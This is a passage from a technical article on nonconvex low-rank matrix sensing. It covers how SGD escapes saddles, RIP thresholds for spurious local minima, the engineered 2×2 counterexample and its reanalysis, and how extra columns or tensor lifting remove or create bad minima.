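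With Gaussian measurements, the two kinds of theorem can be combined. For δ = 1/10, a point with a small gradient that is far from every correct factor has curvature below −0.2σ, where σ is again the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*. If ε is small enough that √(ρε) < 0.2σ, the algorithm's guarantee rules out such points.

### What plain SGD can rely on

Most people who run SGD add no extra noise. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2018) gave the first rate for this plain version. It assumes that, at every point, the stochastic gradient has some minimum average squared size along the direction of lowest curvature. *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points* (Fang, Lin and Zhang, 2019) reached a much better rate, but requires noise that spreads out in every direction. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli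 and colleagues, 2019) instead analysed SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step.

| Method | Noise the theorem needs | Steps, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient with occasional kicks (Jin and colleagues, 2017) | Kicks drawn from a small ball | 1/ε² |
| SGD with added noise (Jin and colleagues, 2019) | Gaussian noise at every step | 1/ε⁴, or d/ε⁴ if the single-term gradients are not Lipschitz |
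| Plain SGD (Daneshmand and colleagues) | Sampling noise along the direction of lowest curvature | 1/ε¹⁰ |
| Plain SGD (Fang and colleagues) | Sampling noise in every direction | 1/ε^3.5 |

The rates are not fully comparable because a full-gradient step uses all the measurements, and Daneshmand and colleagues require curvature above −ε, which is stricter than −√(ρε) when ε is small. Still, at ε = 0.01, the two rates for plain SGD are 10²⁰ and 10⁷.

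Neither of these noise assumptions holds for the factored loss. For a symmetric Aᵢ, the gradient from a single measurement is 4(⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)AᵢX. This is zero at X = 0 for every i, so SGD started there never moves. At a saddle where one column of X is zero, the same column of every single-measurement gradient is also zero. A run leaves such a saddle by adding a missing eigenvector to that column, so the sampling noise gives no push in the direction needed to escape. A random start helps because it gives the column a nonzero component that can grow.

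Sampling noise can hold SGD at such a saddle if the steps are large. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study saddles where the noise vanishes. In an example of such a saddle, each SGD step uses one of two losses, −uw or 0.5uw, with equal probability. The average loss is −0.25uw, which has a strict saddle at the origin and falls along the line u = w. On this line, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the saddle by either 1 + η or |1 − η/2|.

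With η = 0.1, the factors are 1.1 and 0.95. Their product is more than 1, so SGD moves away. With η = 1.2, the factors are 2.2 and 0.4, their product is 0.88, and SGD converges to the saddle. (The component along u = −w also shrinks.) Full-batch gradient descent with the same large step multiplies the distance by 1.3 at each iteration and escapes. For small steps, the average curvature determines the outcome, and SGD leaves a strict saddle much as gradient descent does.

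### Flat points and true minima

All of these theorems use negative curvature, so they fail at degenerate saddles. Musat and Boumal give the example f(x) = x³, which has zero slope and zero curvature at 0 but takes lower values to the left. With step size 0.1, gradient descent from any start between 0 and 1 approaches 0 and never crosses it. The bad starts fill an interval, so a random start can easily be one of them. In one dimension, a little noise would carry the iterate across, but there is no efficient remedy for all such points unless P = NP. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016) gives an algorithm that uses third derivatives to leave some degenerate saddles, and proves that ruling out descent to fourth order is NP-hard even for well-behaved functions.

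The theorems also don't guarantee escape from a spurious local minimum, because it is a second-order critical point and an algorithm that returns it has met its guarantee. The 2015 proof for noisy SGD also shows that an iterate close enough to a local minimum stays close, with high probability, for about 1/η² steps, where η is the step size. With η = 0.001, that is on the order of a million steps, and the argument is the same for good and bad minima. Larger noise or much longer runs might still get SGD out, but proving this would require a different argument from the one for saddles.

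## A two-by-two example at the RIP threshold, and SGD on engineered bad minima

The landscape theorem for Gaussian measurements stops at δ = 1/5, and its proof does not show what happens beyond that. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues went looking for measurements that satisfy RIP and still produce a bad local minimum. Their smallest instance has the ground truth M* = e₁e₁ᵀ, a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. Three matrices measure it:

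| Entry | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | √2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off-diagonal entries | 0 | √(3/2) | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1/√2 | 0 | √(3/2) |

Recovering M* from these measurements requires no optimisation. The data are (√2, 0, 0), so the third measurement gives M₂₂ = 0, the second gives M₁₂ = 0, and the first then gives M₁₁ = 1. Any difficulty comes from writing the matrix as xxᵀ and running descent on x.

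For a symmetric error matrix E, the three squared measurements add up to

‖𝒜(E)‖² = 3‖E‖² − (E₁₁ − E₂₂)².

The operator leaves the squared size of diag(1, −1) unchanged and triples that of every matrix perpendicular to it, so κ = 3 and δ = 1/2.

The point x = (0, 1/√2) is a second-order critical point that does not recover M*. The gradient there is zero and the Hessian is diag(0, 8), but the loss is 1.5, and the only nonzero entry of xxᵀ = diag(0, 1/2) is in the wrong corner. The error is diag(−1, 1/2), and 90% of its squared norm lies along diag(1, −1), the direction the measurements weight least.

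Zhang and colleagues ran SGD on this loss 100,000 times. Each run started from a standard normal x and took 1,000 steps with learning rate 0.001 and momentum 0.9, so each step also repeated nine tenths of the previous one. SGD found the truth in 87,947 runs, a failure rate of 12.1% ± 0.3 points (three standard deviations). The failed trajectory they plotted ends at the bad point, which they called a spurious local minimum. They concluded that SGD "can occasionally be defeated" by such minima.

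### Searching for the worst measurements

The example came out of a systematic search. The trick is to fix M* and the point X that is supposed to be bad, and to treat the measurements as the unknown. Write E = XXᵀ − M* as before. Then X is a second-order critical point if, for every matrix U of the same shape,

⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(XUᵀ + UXᵀ)⟩ = 0

2⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(UUᵀ)⟩ + ‖𝒜(XUᵀ + UXᵀ)‖² ≥ 0.

The first line sets the gradient to zero and the second rules out negative curvature. Both depend on the measurements only through inner products of the form ⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(F)⟩, which are linear in H = 𝒜ᵀ𝒜. So for fixed X and M*, the set of H that make X a bad point is convex, even though the loss is not convex in X.

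Among these operators, Zhang and colleagues look for the one with the smallest condition number:

maximise η subject to ηI ⪯ H ⪯ I and the two conditions above.

The condition ηI ⪯ H ⪯ I means that H scales the squared size of every matrix by a factor between η and 1. A standard semidefinite programming solver finds the largest η, and the condition number is 1/η. Factoring H then gives a set of measurement matrices.

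This program controls the stretching of all matrices, while RIP concerns only those of low rank, so the program could miss an operator that stretches low-rank matrices evenly and others unevenly. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that the stricter condition does not change the result. If M* = ZZᵀ, only the space spanned by the columns of X and Z matters, and it has at most 2r dimensions. Every matrix confined to that space has rank at most 2r, so RIP and the ordinary condition number agree there. Outside it, H can be the identity. This is a little surprising, because checking whether a given operator satisfies RIP is NP-hard, yet finding the best-conditioned counterexample for a given X and Z takes polynomial time. The reduction also makes the search practical. Without it, the program could be solved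 only for matrices of up to about 12 rows. With it, the computation grows only linearly with the number of rows, and the researchers handled ranks up to 10.

For rank one, the 2018 paper solves a version of the program by hand. If x and z are nonzero and do not lie on the same line, there is an operator with δ below 1 for which zzᵀ is the ground truth and x is a strict local minimum. RIP with some δ below 1 therefore puts almost no restriction on where bad minima can be. However, the required δ can be very close to 1, so this result alone does not determine how small δ must be to rule out bad minima.

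Working with 𝒜ᵀ𝒜 instead of 𝒜 has also been useful in other problems. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (2025) does this when the entries of the factor must be nonnegative. It constructs strict spurious local minima with δ arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive threshold on δ can rule them out under that constraint.

### The threshold for rank one

In 2018 the evidence that δ = 1/2 is the true limit was numerical. For matrices with up to 10 rows and ranks 1 and 2, Zhang and colleagues drew random pairs x and z and solved the program for three hours per setting. They never found a counterexample with δ below 1/2. The 2019 paper turns this into a theorem for rank one:

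- If δ < 1/2, every second-order critical point of the factored loss satisfies xxᵀ = M*.
- If δ ≥ 1/2, some operator with that δ has a second-order critical point that does not.

The proof looks for the smallest δ at which a counterexample exists. With rank one, the answer for a given pair depends only on the angle between x and z and on the ratio of their lengths. The program is still awkward to solve exactly, so Zhang and colleagues relax it and get a closed formula that bounds δ from below. Suppose x is perpendicular to z, and let t = ‖x‖²/‖z‖². For t up to about 0.65, the formula is

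δ ≥ (1 − t)² + t²,

which is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Other angles and lengths give larger values. The 2 × 2 example sits exactly at this minimum, with x perpendicular to z and ‖x‖² half of ‖z‖². It extends to any number of rows if the extra directions are measured evenly.

Their plot of δ over all angles and lengths shows that x can be a bad point with δ below 0.9 only if it is between half as long and as long as z, and at an angle of more than 45° to it. So with moderately uneven measurements, bad points can appear only in this small part of the space.

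For higher ranks, the 2019 paper relied only on random sampling. In 10,000 random pairs of each rank, the smallest δ was close to 1/2 for rank 1, about 0.8 for rank 2 and about 0.97 for rank 3. The researchers took this as a sign that higher ranks are generically easier, but warned that rare bad pairs could exist. McRae and Zhang have since shown that they do, and that the threshold is 1/2 at every rank when r = r*, though it changes when the factor has extra columns. Random sampling can easily miss the worst pair because it mostly draws typical ones.

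Beyond the threshold, the 2019 paper gives a local guarantee instead. For rank one, there is no bad second-order critical point within relative distance ε of M*, measured as ‖xxᵀ − M*‖ ≤ ε‖M*‖, provided that

δ < √(1 − ε²/(2(1 − ε))) and ε ≤ 0.618.

For κ = 100, this clears a neighbourhood of about 24%. A descent method must also stay inside the neighbourhood, and the loss can certify that. When δ is at least 0.787, it is enough to start at a point x₀ with

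f(x₀) < (1 − δ)² f(0).

From there, any method that never increases the loss and converges to a second-order critical point recovers M*. At κ = 100, the condition requires a starting loss below 0.04% of the loss at the origin, which is hard to achieve with an initial guess. SGD can increase the loss from one step to the next, so the guarantee applies to it only heuristically, if the final loss is no higher than the starting loss.

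### Checking the example by hand

The 2 × 2 loss is a polynomial in two variables, and one can check every claim about it directly. What follows is a calculation from the published matrices. Substituting xxᵀ − M* into the three measurements gives

f(x) = 2(x₁² − 1)² + 8x₁²x₂² − 2x₂² + 2x₂⁴.

At (0, 1/√2) this is 1.5 and the Hessian is diag(0, 8), as published. But one curvature is zero, so the point need not be a minimum. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂² = 0.48, the loss is 1.4994. More generally, along the curve x₂² = 1/2 − 2x₁², which passes through the bad point, the loss is exactly

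f = 3/2 − 6x₁⁴.

The loss falls on both sides of the point at fourth order, so the point is a degenerate saddle, not a local minimum. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues correctly described it as a "second-order critical point".

The rest of the landscape is simple. The partial derivatives are

∂f/∂x₁ = 8x₁(x₁² + 2x₂² − 1)

∂f/∂x₂ = 4x₂(4x₁² + 2x₂² − 1).

If neither coordinate is zero, both brackets must be zero, and subtracting one from the other gives x₁ = 0, a contradiction. The critical points are therefore the two correct answers (±1, 0), the two bad points (0, ±1/√2), and the origin, where both curvatures are negative. Gradient flow reaches a correct answer from every start with x₁ ≠ 0. Strictly speaking, the loss has no spurious local minimum.

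Leaving the bad point takes a long time, however. Near it, x₂ settles quickly onto the curve above, and x₁ then obeys

ẋ₁ ≈ 24x₁³.

The speed is proportional to the cube of the distance, rather than to the distance as at a strict saddle, so escaping from a starting value x₁ takes about 1/(48x₁²) units of time. That is about 2 units from x₁ = 0.1 and about 208 from x₁ = 0.01. With step size 0.001 and no momentum, gradient descent takes about 208,000 steps to cover 208 units.

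The runs in the experiment had much less time than that. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies each gradient's total effect by ten, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 cover at most about 10 units of time. A run that follows the flow and arrives with x₁ below about 0.045 cannot escape in that time. A run can arrive that close to the line x₁ = 0 without starting there. While x₁ is small, the flow keeps the ratio x₁/x₂² nearly constant, so if x₂ starts large, x₁ shrinks along with it. From a start at (0.2, 2), x₁ falls to about 0.025 by the time x₂ settles, and the flow then needs about 33 units of time to escape.

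The 12% is therefore the share of runs still stuck after 1,000 steps of this size. It does not measure the basin of a bad minimum, because under gradient flow the starting points that end at the bad point form a line, which has no area.

### Sampling noise at the bad point

SGD that starts on the line x₁ = 0 never leaves it. All three squared measurements depend on x₁ only through x₁², so every single-measurement gradient has a zero first component on that line. The noise in SGD's steps therefore can't help it escape, even though there is no barrier to cross.

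Close to the line, the noise is a hindrance. Near the bad point, an SGD step of size η without momentum multiplies x₁ by about 1 + 6η if it draws the first measurement, by 1 − 6η if it draws the second, and by 1 if it draws the third. The average factor is 1, but the product of the factors is what matters, as in the example of Ziyin and colleagues. One step of each kind multiplies x₁ by 1 − 36η², which is less than 1.

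Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study the same effect in neural networks. They call a set that SGD can never leave an invariant set, and show that mirror symmetries like the one between x₁ and −x₁ create them. For a continuous-time model of SGD in one dimension, they prove that such a set attracts nearby runs if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L is the average loss and D is the strength of the sampling noise, which grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. At the bad point of the 2 × 2 example the curvature along x₁ is zero, so by this criterion any noise at all would do.

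In this two-dimensional example, x₂ also jitters around 1/√2. To leading order in η, this jitter slightly lowers the average of x₂², which favours growth of x₁ and cancels half of the shrinkage. The cubic growth exceeds the remaining half only once x₁ is above about √(0.75η), which is 0.027 for η = 0.001. Momentum raises this value by increasing the effective step. With a fixed learning rate, some of the stranded runs may therefore never escape, although gradient flow from the same points would.

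A small random push added to x itself would help, because the push has a component along x₁. The guarantees for perturbed descent do not cover degenerate saddles, but *One-dimensional System Arising in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) shows that, in one dimension, enough noise makes the process avoid them too.

### True minima just above the threshold

A slightly less even operator turns the degenerate saddle into a real minimum. McRae and Zhang use a family of operators that weaken a single direction by an adjustable amount. In the 2 × 2 case, with c = 1 − 1/κ, the loss becomes

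f(x) = (x₁² − 1)² + 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ − (c/2)(x₁² − 1 − x₂²)².

For κ = 3 this is the 2018 loss divided by 3. For any κ above 1 there is a critical point at

x₁ = 0, x₂² = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1),

where the loss is 2/(κ + 1). The curvature along x₂ is positive, and the curvature along x₁ is 8x₂² − 4. That is positive exactly when x₂² exceeds 1/2, which means κ above 3. From there on, the bad point is a strict local minimum, and a pair of saddles separates it from the correct answers. Working out the loss at those saddles gives 1/(2c) − 1/4.

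| κ | x₂² at the bad point | Curvature along x₁ | Loss at the bad point | Loss at the saddles beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | −1.33 | 0.667 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 2.55 | 0.182 | 0.306 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 3.84 | 0.020 | 0.255 |

At κ = 4 the minimum is shallow. An iterate's loss only has to rise from 0.4 to 0.417 for it to escape, and a modest amount of noise in the right direction could be enough. At κ = 100 the wrong solution fits the data nearly as well as the true one, and the loss at the barrier around it is more than twelve times the loss at the minimum.

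McRae and Zhang report that, once κ is strictly above the threshold, local optimisation from random starts occasionally converges to the bad point they constructed. The basin of a strict minimum contains a neighbourhood of it, so a start drawn from a normal distribution has a positive probability of falling inside. From such a start, descent with small steps fails no matter how long it runs. Their result is better evidence for the 2018 claim than the 2018 example is.

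The behaviour of a short run also does not change abruptly as κ crosses 3. At κ = 2.9 the landscape is benign and the bad point is a strict saddle, but its negative curvature is tiny. With the loss scaled as in the 2018 example, the curvature along x₁ is −0.30, so x₁ grows by a factor of about 20 in 10 units of time. A run that arrives near the saddle with x₁ = 0.001 has reached only 0.02 when the time budget ends. The threshold separates eventual success from permanent failure, but does not determine how quickly a run succeeds.

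### Twelve dimensions

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used the convex search to build two instances with 12 × 12 matrices and test how often SGD encounters engineered minima in larger problems. They ran SGD with batch size one and momentum 0.9 for 10,000 steps, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They chose starting points on a path from the engineered bad point to a random Gaussian point.

| | First instance | Second instance |
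|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| δ | about 0.97 | 1/2 |
| Size of the bad matrix relative to M* | about 4 | 1/2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Started at the bad point | stays there, with error above 100% | stays there |
| Failures from 1,000 random starts | 0 | 59 |

In the first instance, all 1,000 random starts recovered M* to within 1%, although its condition number κ is about 25 times that of the second and should have made it much harder. In the second, 59 of 1,000 runs (5.9%, ±2.2 points at three standard deviations) ended with an error above 50%, fluctuating around the engineered point.

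Other random choices of X and Z mostly behaved like the first instance, even with κ around 10,000, and an occasional well-conditioned instance behaved like the second. So κ is a poor guide to whether SGD will fail on a given instance.

The 2018 paper starts runs at the bad point to check that it is a true local minimum, and treats the results as confirmation. They are weak evidence, because in the 2 × 2 example SGD started at the bad point never leaves the line x₁ = 0 either, even though the point is a saddle.

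The engineered point in the second instance must also have a direction of zero curvature, because δ is exactly 1/2 and the point has the same angle and relative length as the one in the 2 × 2 example. For this angle and length, the 2018 paper gives an operator with δ of about 0.45 that makes the gradient zero at the same point, though not all the curvatures positive. If every curvature under the original operator were positive, mixing in a little of this other operator would keep the gradient at zero and the curvatures positive while pushing δ below 1/2, which the 2019 theorem rules out. Both failure rates in the 2018 paper, 12% and 5.9%, therefore come from points where the loss is flat to second order in some direction. At least in the 2 × 2 case, many of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

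SGD succeeded in all 1,000 runs on the first instance, so failures from Gaussian starts are rare, probably below 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues say that SGD either escaped the engineered minimum or avoided it altogether, but they report no full-batch runs that could distinguish the two.

### Does a guarantee need a landscape without bad minima?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2018 that exact recovery guarantees "will generally require a proof of no spurious local minima". This is hard to dispute for a theorem that covers every operator with a given δ and promises that small-step descent succeeds with probability one from a random start. A single operator with a strict bad minimum refutes such a theorem, and such operators exist for every δ above 1/2.

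However, the absence of spurious minima is not enough to guarantee success in practice. The 2 × 2 loss has none, but SGD still failed to find the answer in an eighth of the runs.

It is also stronger than some guarantees need. The 2019 local theorem allows bad minima but requires a start good enough for descent to avoid them. An algorithm can also be designed to escape them, like the deterministic method in *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing* (2026). Its tests include a matrix completion problem designed to have many deep local minima, and a case from a real system in which spurious minima appeared in simulation.

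## Extra columns: when a larger search rank removes bad minima and when it creates them

The counterexamples so far varied the measurements and gave the factor X only as many columns as the true rank. Zhang (2022), in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, kept the measurements fixed and added columns. The test was a 5 × 5 problem with true rank 2, built so that the loss has a bad second-order critical point when X has three columns. Every run started within 0.05 of that point and used gradient descent with momentum and full gradients, so there was no sampling noise. About 95 of 100 runs stayed stuck with three columns, while all 100 succeeded with four.

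The measurements, the step size, the momentum and the distance from the bad point were the same in both sets of runs. Only the loss changed, gaining a direction of descent at that point. This is strong evidence that the landscape can determine the outcome, but the runs don't show how often an ordinary random start would have ended at the bad point.

### Why a spare column helps

At a bad point, X lacks some direction that M* contains. A descent method can only add that direction by putting it in one of X's columns. If the column is already in use, the new entries multiply the old ones and create errors elsewhere in XXᵀ, which doesn't happen if the column is empty. A second-order critical point with an empty column (possibly after a rotation) is always a global minimum, so all r columns must be in use at a bad point.

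When X uses all its columns, the error is large, and this limits how well conditioned the measurements can be. Take M* = zzᵀ, write E = XXᵀ − M* as before, and let S = 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(E), which is half the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix XXᵀ. Let α and β be the smallest and largest factors by which 𝒜 scales the squared size of a matrix of rank at most r + 1.

1. At a critical point SX = 0, so ‖𝒜(E)‖² = ⟨S, E⟩ = −zᵀSz. Only the part of z outside the column space of X contributes. Call it v.

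2. Rotate the columns so that the weakest one is as short as possible, with squared length σ. Adding a little of v to this column must not give negative curvature, which requires −vᵀSv ≤ βσ‖v‖².

3. Together these give α‖E‖² ≤ βσ‖v‖².

4. If X is perpendicular to z, then ‖E‖² is at least rσ² + ‖z‖⁴, which is at least 2√r σ‖z‖². Other positions of X lead to the same final bound.

A bad point can therefore exist only if κ = β/α is at least 2√r. Weighting the parts of E inside and outside the column space differently raises this lower bound to 1 + 2√r.

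### How many columns are enough

For general r*, Zhang proved that there are no bad second-order critical points if

r > (κ − 1)² r*/4,

where κ compares the stretching of all symmetric matrices, whatever their rank. McRae and Zhang need the bound only for matrices of rank at most r + r*, and also cover rectangular factors and noise. Their condition is

κ at rank r + r* < 1 + 2√(r/r*).

When r = r*, the limit on κ is the familiar 3. Raising r to four times the true rank increases the limit to 5, and 25 times the true rank increases it to 11. No weaker condition on κ alone would rule out bad points, because some operator has one at every κ at or above the limit. The 2022 paper had left a small gap between its counterexample and this limit. For r* = 2 and r = 3, the counterexample has κ = 3.83, but bad points are possible from κ = 3.45.

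Because of the square root, badly conditioned measurements require a very large search rank. At κ = 100, which is at the low end for real deterministic operators, the search rank must exceed 2,450 times the true rank. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and rank 10, the factor would need 24,503 columns, more than the matrix itself has. The landscape is benign for any such operator once r reaches the number of rows, but the factor is then no smaller than the matrix.

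Spare columns also slow gradient descent. Zhang notes that when r exceeds r*, the error no longer shrinks by a constant factor per step, though a preconditioned version of the method restores that rate. With noisy data, spare columns can also fit the noise. In McRae and Zhang's bound, the error of an unpenalised fit grows like √(r + r*). A nuclear-norm penalty matched to the noise removes this growth, so that at any search rank the error has the same order as the convex program's.

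### A minimum that appears only at rank four

The search rank r enters the sharp condition twice. Adding columns raises the limit on κ, but it also lets the error have higher rank, so κ must stay below the limit over a larger set of matrices. If the measurements work well for low ranks but badly for some higher rank, a wider factor can reach a matrix that a narrower one could not.

McRae and Zhang build operators with exactly this defect. Here is the symmetric version with r* = 1, a bad point of rank 4 and κ = 6. The truth is again M* = e₁e₁ᵀ, now in a matrix with at least eight rows. Let G be the diagonal matrix with 1/√2 in the first place, −1/√8 in the next four and 0 after that. Its squared entries add up to 1. (The general formula printed with their example gives G a length of 1/√2, but the calculation that follows it needs length 1, as used here.) The measurements satisfy

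‖𝒜(E)‖² = ‖E‖² − (5/6)⟨G, E⟩².

The measurements reduce the squared size of G to a sixth of its value and leave everything perpendicular to G unchanged. G has rank five, and a matrix of rank two can have at most 5/8 of its squared size along G. The measurements therefore keep at least 1 − (5/6)(5/8) = 23/48 of that matrix's squared size, so κ at rank two is only 48/23 ≈ 2.09.

At the bad point, the four columns of X are e₂, e₃, e₄ and e₅, each scaled to squared length 5/14. The first diagonal entry of the error is then −1 and the next four are 0.357, and 97% of the error's squared size lies along G. The loss is 0.286, about half its value at the origin. With fewer columns, X can use only some of these directions, and the best-scaled version of the point is a saddle. The table gives the curvature there towards e₁, the missing direction.

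| Search rank r | κ at rank r + 1 | Limit, 1 + 2√r | Curvature towards e₁ | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 | −1.21 | benign |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | −0.84 | benign |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | −0.36 | benign |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.29 | spurious minimum |
| 5 | 6 | 5.47 | −1.14 | benign, but not covered by the theorem |
| 6 | 6 | 5.90 | −1.14 | benign, but not covered by the theorem |
| 7 | 6 | 6.29 | −1.14 | benign |

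The theorem gives no guarantee at ranks 5 and 6, but a direct argument covers both for this operator. At a critical point, XXᵀ must agree on its column space with M* + (5/6)⟨G, E⟩G. That matrix has at most five nonzero eigenvalues, so if X has six columns, some rotation makes one of them zero. If X has five linearly independent columns, then E = (5/6)⟨G, E⟩G, which is possible only if E = 0. Every critical point with E ≠ 0 therefore has a zero column after a rotation, and the loss can be decreased by changing that column. At the rank-four point, adding a fifth column se₁ changes the loss by −(4/7)s² + (7/12)s⁴, which is negative for positive s until s is almost 1.

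With this operator, a user is therefore safe setting the search rank to the true rank or to five or more, but not to four, which a user might pick to allow a modest margin. The convex program also recovers M* here, by a guarantee McRae and Zhang cite for a convex method that holds up to κ = 5.8 at rank 2r*.

In this example, search ranks below a third of the bad rank remain benign however weakly the operator measures G. But a small δ at rank 2r* does not rule out spurious minima at larger search ranks. For any δ > 0 and any search rank of at least r*/δ, some operator with that δ has a spurious minimum, though the operator may differ for each search rank. With r* = 1 and δ = 0.05, which is well within even the 2016 guarantee for one column, 20 columns can be enough to create a bad minimum.

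The benefit of adding columns therefore depends on κ not rising much with rank, which is hard to check on a real operator.

### The same effect with Gaussian measurements

An engineered operator may not resemble those used in practice, so McRae and Zhang also tested random ones. They generated 50 × 51 matrices of rank 2 with both singular values equal to 1, took 475 exact Gaussian measurements, and minimised the factored loss from random starts. They repeated this for 50 draws of the measurements and a range of search ranks. The optimiser was a Newton-type trust-region method, so its failures are unlikely to come from the slow escape from saddles that affects gradient descent.

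The runs recovered M* at r = 2. At slightly larger r, spurious local minima appeared and the average error rose, but the minima disappeared again as r increased further. This matches the pattern in the table, though nobody designed these measurements to produce it.

But RIP cannot explain the pattern. A rank-2 matrix of this size has 198 degrees of freedom, so 475 measurements are not many. By the estimate used earlier for Gaussian operators, κ is already above 20 at r = 2, where the runs succeed. By r = 8, RIP fails altogether. The matrices whose columns lie in a fixed ten-dimensional space have rank at most ten and form a linear space of dimension 510, so all 475 measurements are zero for some nonzero matrix among them.

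From then on, many matrices can fit the data perfectly. The experiment included a tiny nuclear-norm penalty, with λ = 0.0001, to make the global minimum unique. The success at large r is therefore partly due to this penalty, which favors small matrices, and not only to the extra columns. At r = 50 the factored problem is equivalent to the convex one, so the bad minima must be gone by then. McRae and Zhang cite a counting argument that gives a benign landscape from r = 31, but only after a random linear term is added to the loss. They leave open why the bad minima vanish earlier and why such minima appear at all.

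A bad minimum at large r does not necessarily make every method fail. McRae and Zhang point out that existing guarantees for gradient descent from a very small initialization require RIP only at about the true rank, so such runs may well avoid minima that the landscape theorem cannot rule out.

### More room than a matrix allows

Giving a factor more columns than the matrix has rows doesn't help, and for large κ even that many columns is too few. In *Over-parametrization via Lifting for Low-rank Matrix Sensing*, Ma, Molybog and colleagues (2023) avoid this limit by replacing the vector x with a tensor, an array that can have more than two indices. For M* = zzᵀ with n rows and a lifting order l, the new variable w has nˡ entries. A vector x corresponds to the tensor of all products of l of its entries, so for l = 3 the entries are xᵢxⱼxₖ. The data become products of l measurements, and the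 lifted loss is again a sum of squared errors, but w doesn't have to come from a vector.

A bad critical point x̂ of the original loss is still a critical point after lifting. Its curvature changes, and a short calculation from the definitions shows how. Let u be the direction in which S has its most negative eigenvalue, and define three numbers:

- q = ⟨𝒜(uuᵀ), 𝒜(M*)⟩, the pull of the data towards u
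- p = ⟨𝒜(uuᵀ), 𝒜(x̂x̂ᵀ)⟩, the part of that pull that x̂ already accounts for
- s = ‖𝒜(x̂uᵀ)‖², the cost of mixing u with x̂

In the original problem, the curvature along u is proportional to p − q + 2s. In the lifted problem, the corresponding curvature is proportional to

pˡ − qˡ + 2sˡ.

If q is the largest of the three, its power eventually outgrows the others. Then a point that was a minimum because p + 2s exceeded q becomes a strict saddle.

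Take the 2 × 2 family from the previous section at κ = 4, where the bad point is a true minimum. There q = 0.625, p = 0.225 and s = 0.3, so the original expression is +0.2. With l = 3 it is −0.18, and eight variables in place of two are enough to open a way out. At κ = 100 the three numbers are 0.505, 0.485 and 0.490. The first odd l that makes the expression negative is 35, and the lifted variable then has about 34 billion entries, for a problem that began with two. (The theory uses odd l.)

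Ma and colleagues prove the conversion to strict saddles under technical conditions and bound the l required. *Algorithmic Regularization in Tensor Optimization* (2023) extends the analysis to critical points of the lifted loss that are not global minima, and shows that these also become strict saddles once l is large enough. Lifting thus supports the same conclusion as the extra column, since gradient descent that would stay at x̂ in the original problem can leave its lifted copy.

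### Using the escape direction without the tensor

Lifting is computationally impractical for all but tiny problems. *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing* puts the practical limit at about n = 10 and proposes a way to compute where descent in the tensor space would lead without forming the tensor. Ordinary gradient descent runs until it stalls at a point X̂. The method then finds u and the weakest direction of X̂, inserts them into a closed-form expression for t simulated steps in the lifted problem, and converts the result back to a matrix. Gradient descent restarts from that matrix.

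For rank one, one version of the formula is a multiple of u,

x̌ = ρ^(1/l) (1 − ηλˡ)^(t/l) u,

where λ is the negative eigenvalue belonging to u, and ρ and η are small step sizes. The other version is a multiple of 𝒜ᵀ𝒜(ux̂ᵀ + x̂uᵀ)x̂. In both, l and t affect only the length of the jump, and the paper itself describes the method as a structured line search. In the 2 × 2 examples u is e₁, the direction of the truth, so any sensible length leads to success.

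The length of the jump needs to be chosen carefully. In a 3 × 3 case with measurement matrices from a real system, a jump with l = 3 and t = 5,000 led to M*, but one with t = 33,500 landed more than 100 units away from M*, and the descent that followed broke down numerically. With l = 7, all six values of t tested between 1,000 and two million worked.

The theorem behind the method guarantees a lower loss after the jump if the squared error ‖E‖² at the stalled point lies between κσ tr(M*) and twice that value, where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of X̂ᵀX̂ and tr(M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M*. But the argument for spare columns (step 3 is the rank-one case) shows that ‖E‖² is at most κσ tr(M*) at a second-order critical point. The two ranges meet only at their boundary, where the required l is infinite, so the guarantee as stated covers none of the spurious minima it is meant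 for. At κ = 4 in the 2 × 2 family, for example, ‖E‖² is 1.36 and the theorem requires at least 2.4, though the calculation above shows that lifting does work there. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

The largest of these experiments used a perturbed form of matrix completion, with matrices of 40 to 80 rows and 50 trials per setting. A trial succeeded if the final error was below 0.02. Adding the jump clearly raised gradient descent's success rate, although the success rates with and without it fell as the matrices grew and as the weight on the poorly observed entries shrank from 0.15 to 0.10. The loss still had its bad minima, so the improvement came from the change of algorithm alone.

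The comparison with SGD rests on much less evidence. SGD failed to leave the bad point of the 2018 example within the allotted steps, but that point is a degenerate saddle, where slow escape is expected. In a test on a small neural network with quadratic activations, gradient descent and SGD both stalled, while Adam (a popular method with adaptive step sizes) made gradual progress. The jump cut the loss at once. There are no SGD runs for the larger matrices, so it is unknown whether sampling noise would have freed some of the stuck trials without a jump.

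## Matrix completion: random entries and hostile patterns

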